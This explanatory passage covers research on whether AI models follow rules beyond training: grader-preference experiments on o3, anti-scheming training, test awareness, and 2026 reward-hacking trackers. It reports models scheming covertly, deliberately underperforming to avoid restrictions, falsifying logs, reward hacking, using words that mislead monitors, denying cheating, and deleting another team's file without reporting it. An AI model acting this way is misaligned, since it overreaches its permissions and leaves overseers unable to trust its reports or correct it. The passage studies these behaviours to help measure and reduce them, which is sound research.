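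Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what controls a model's behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the behaviour directly. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks that gave them opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader preferred a feature $f$ and the developer's leadership $D$ preferred its opposite. In the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then measured

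$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader and each rate is how often that copy's output has the feature. For example, $f$ could be a compact way of writing loops in Python. If the first copy used it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that everyone shared it.

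The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3 during capability training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small. In a later test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

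To validate the measure, the team applied it to a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack rewards. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second, weaker reward hacker changed far less. All the o3 versions came from before safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

A developer could adapt the method to the consent rule by letting $f$ be the use of records without consent. One copy of the agent would believe that graders reward this and the ethics committee forbids it. The other would believe that graders penalise it and the committee has approved an exception. An agent that followed the guidelines would use the records only with the committee's approval, so its gap would be −100 points. An agent that followed the grader would have a gap of +100, and one that avoided such records out of habit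 would have a gap of zero. This is only a proposal, and real agents would fall somewhere in between.

### Misconduct that disappears from tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to teach models not to scheme, that is, not to pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In training, the models learned to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles prohibited deception, required models to report violations, and allowed no exceptions for unfamiliar situations.

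The models were then tested on 26 evaluations, spanning more than 180 environments, that different researchers had built using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. This is some of the best evidence that compliance with a written rule can carry over to new settings.

The training also made the models more aware that they might be in a test. A model schemed more when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from its chain of thought, and less when they added such reasoning.

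Test awareness could easily account for part of the improvement, but it would have to be almost universal to account for all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose o3 never took covert actions when it suspected a test, and took them as often as before when it didn't. For the rate to fall from 13% to 0.4%, it would have to suspect a test in at least 97% of attempts after training. In conversations that resembled real use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and the company doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

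The work on metagaming gives before-and-after figures for o3's ordinary safety training, from the end of the capability stage to the released model.

| Test | Attempts with metagaming | Attempts with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing badly to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In a third test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI suggests that a model can get through safety training by slightly revising its idea of what the grader rewards, without adopting the principles behind the training.

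The log test looks like a success, but the model may have learned not to write about the grader rather than to be honest for good reasons. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. A cleaner chain of thought is weak evidence by itself when training puts pressure on the chain of thought. The model's vocabulary can also mislead a monitor, because o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. OpenAI's researchers found these terms only after extensive reading by hand.

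A drop in visible misconduct would be stronger evidence that compliance carries over if it persisted when the model had good reason to think nobody was checking. Even careful audits before release can miss a serious problem. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and is trying to repair or remove training environments that reward misconduct.

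### Reward hacking rates in December 2026

The latest independent comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, and models from the two companies took the first seven places. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 hacked the reward in 50.9% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also had some of the highest rates.

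*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the difference between 4% and 60%.

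Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include some outcome-neutral rules. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

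Low rates in one test don't guarantee low rates elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. We also can't tell from the rates why a model behaves well. A model that has learned the guidelines and a model that recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests could both score 0.8%.

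### Training on some rules and testing on others

None of these studies trained a research agent on some ethical guidelines and tested it on others. The anti-scheming study tested the same principles in new environments, and the health-only experiment tested similar traits in new domains. Li and Shi's held-out tasks were new versions of a task whose rule the agent had already learned.

In the marker search, a developer could make the agent's reward depend on four of the five rules and leave out one, such as the rule on reporting every analysis. The instructions would still state all five. The developer would then count how often the agent broke the omitted rule and compare the count with that of an agent trained only on outcomes.

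Knowing the fifth rule would not ensure that the system follows it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

Ideally, researchers would repeat the experiment, leaving a different rule out of training each time. An agent trained to file its analysis plan honestly might report all its analyses without further training, because both rules concern honest records. Training in careful statistics seems less likely to teach an agent to respect consent. In half of the test attempts, the agent should also have good reason to believe that nobody will inspect the logs. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether it respects rules in general or expects to be checked.

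Such an experiment would need about 430 attempts by each agent in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 10% to 5% at the usual significance level. It would also need several training runs, because cheating rates can vary widely between runs.

The developer could also compare ways of teaching the rules. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, *Teaching Claude Why*, in which models that learned from documents explaining the reasons for good conduct did better on new alignment tests than models that learned only from examples of it. Some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's method rewards measured traits, while Anthropic relies more on a written statement of values. Nobody has compared the two directly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Explaining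 to a research agent why patients' consent matters might help most at a hospital whose records look nothing like those in training, because a habit of querying one particular register would be useless there.
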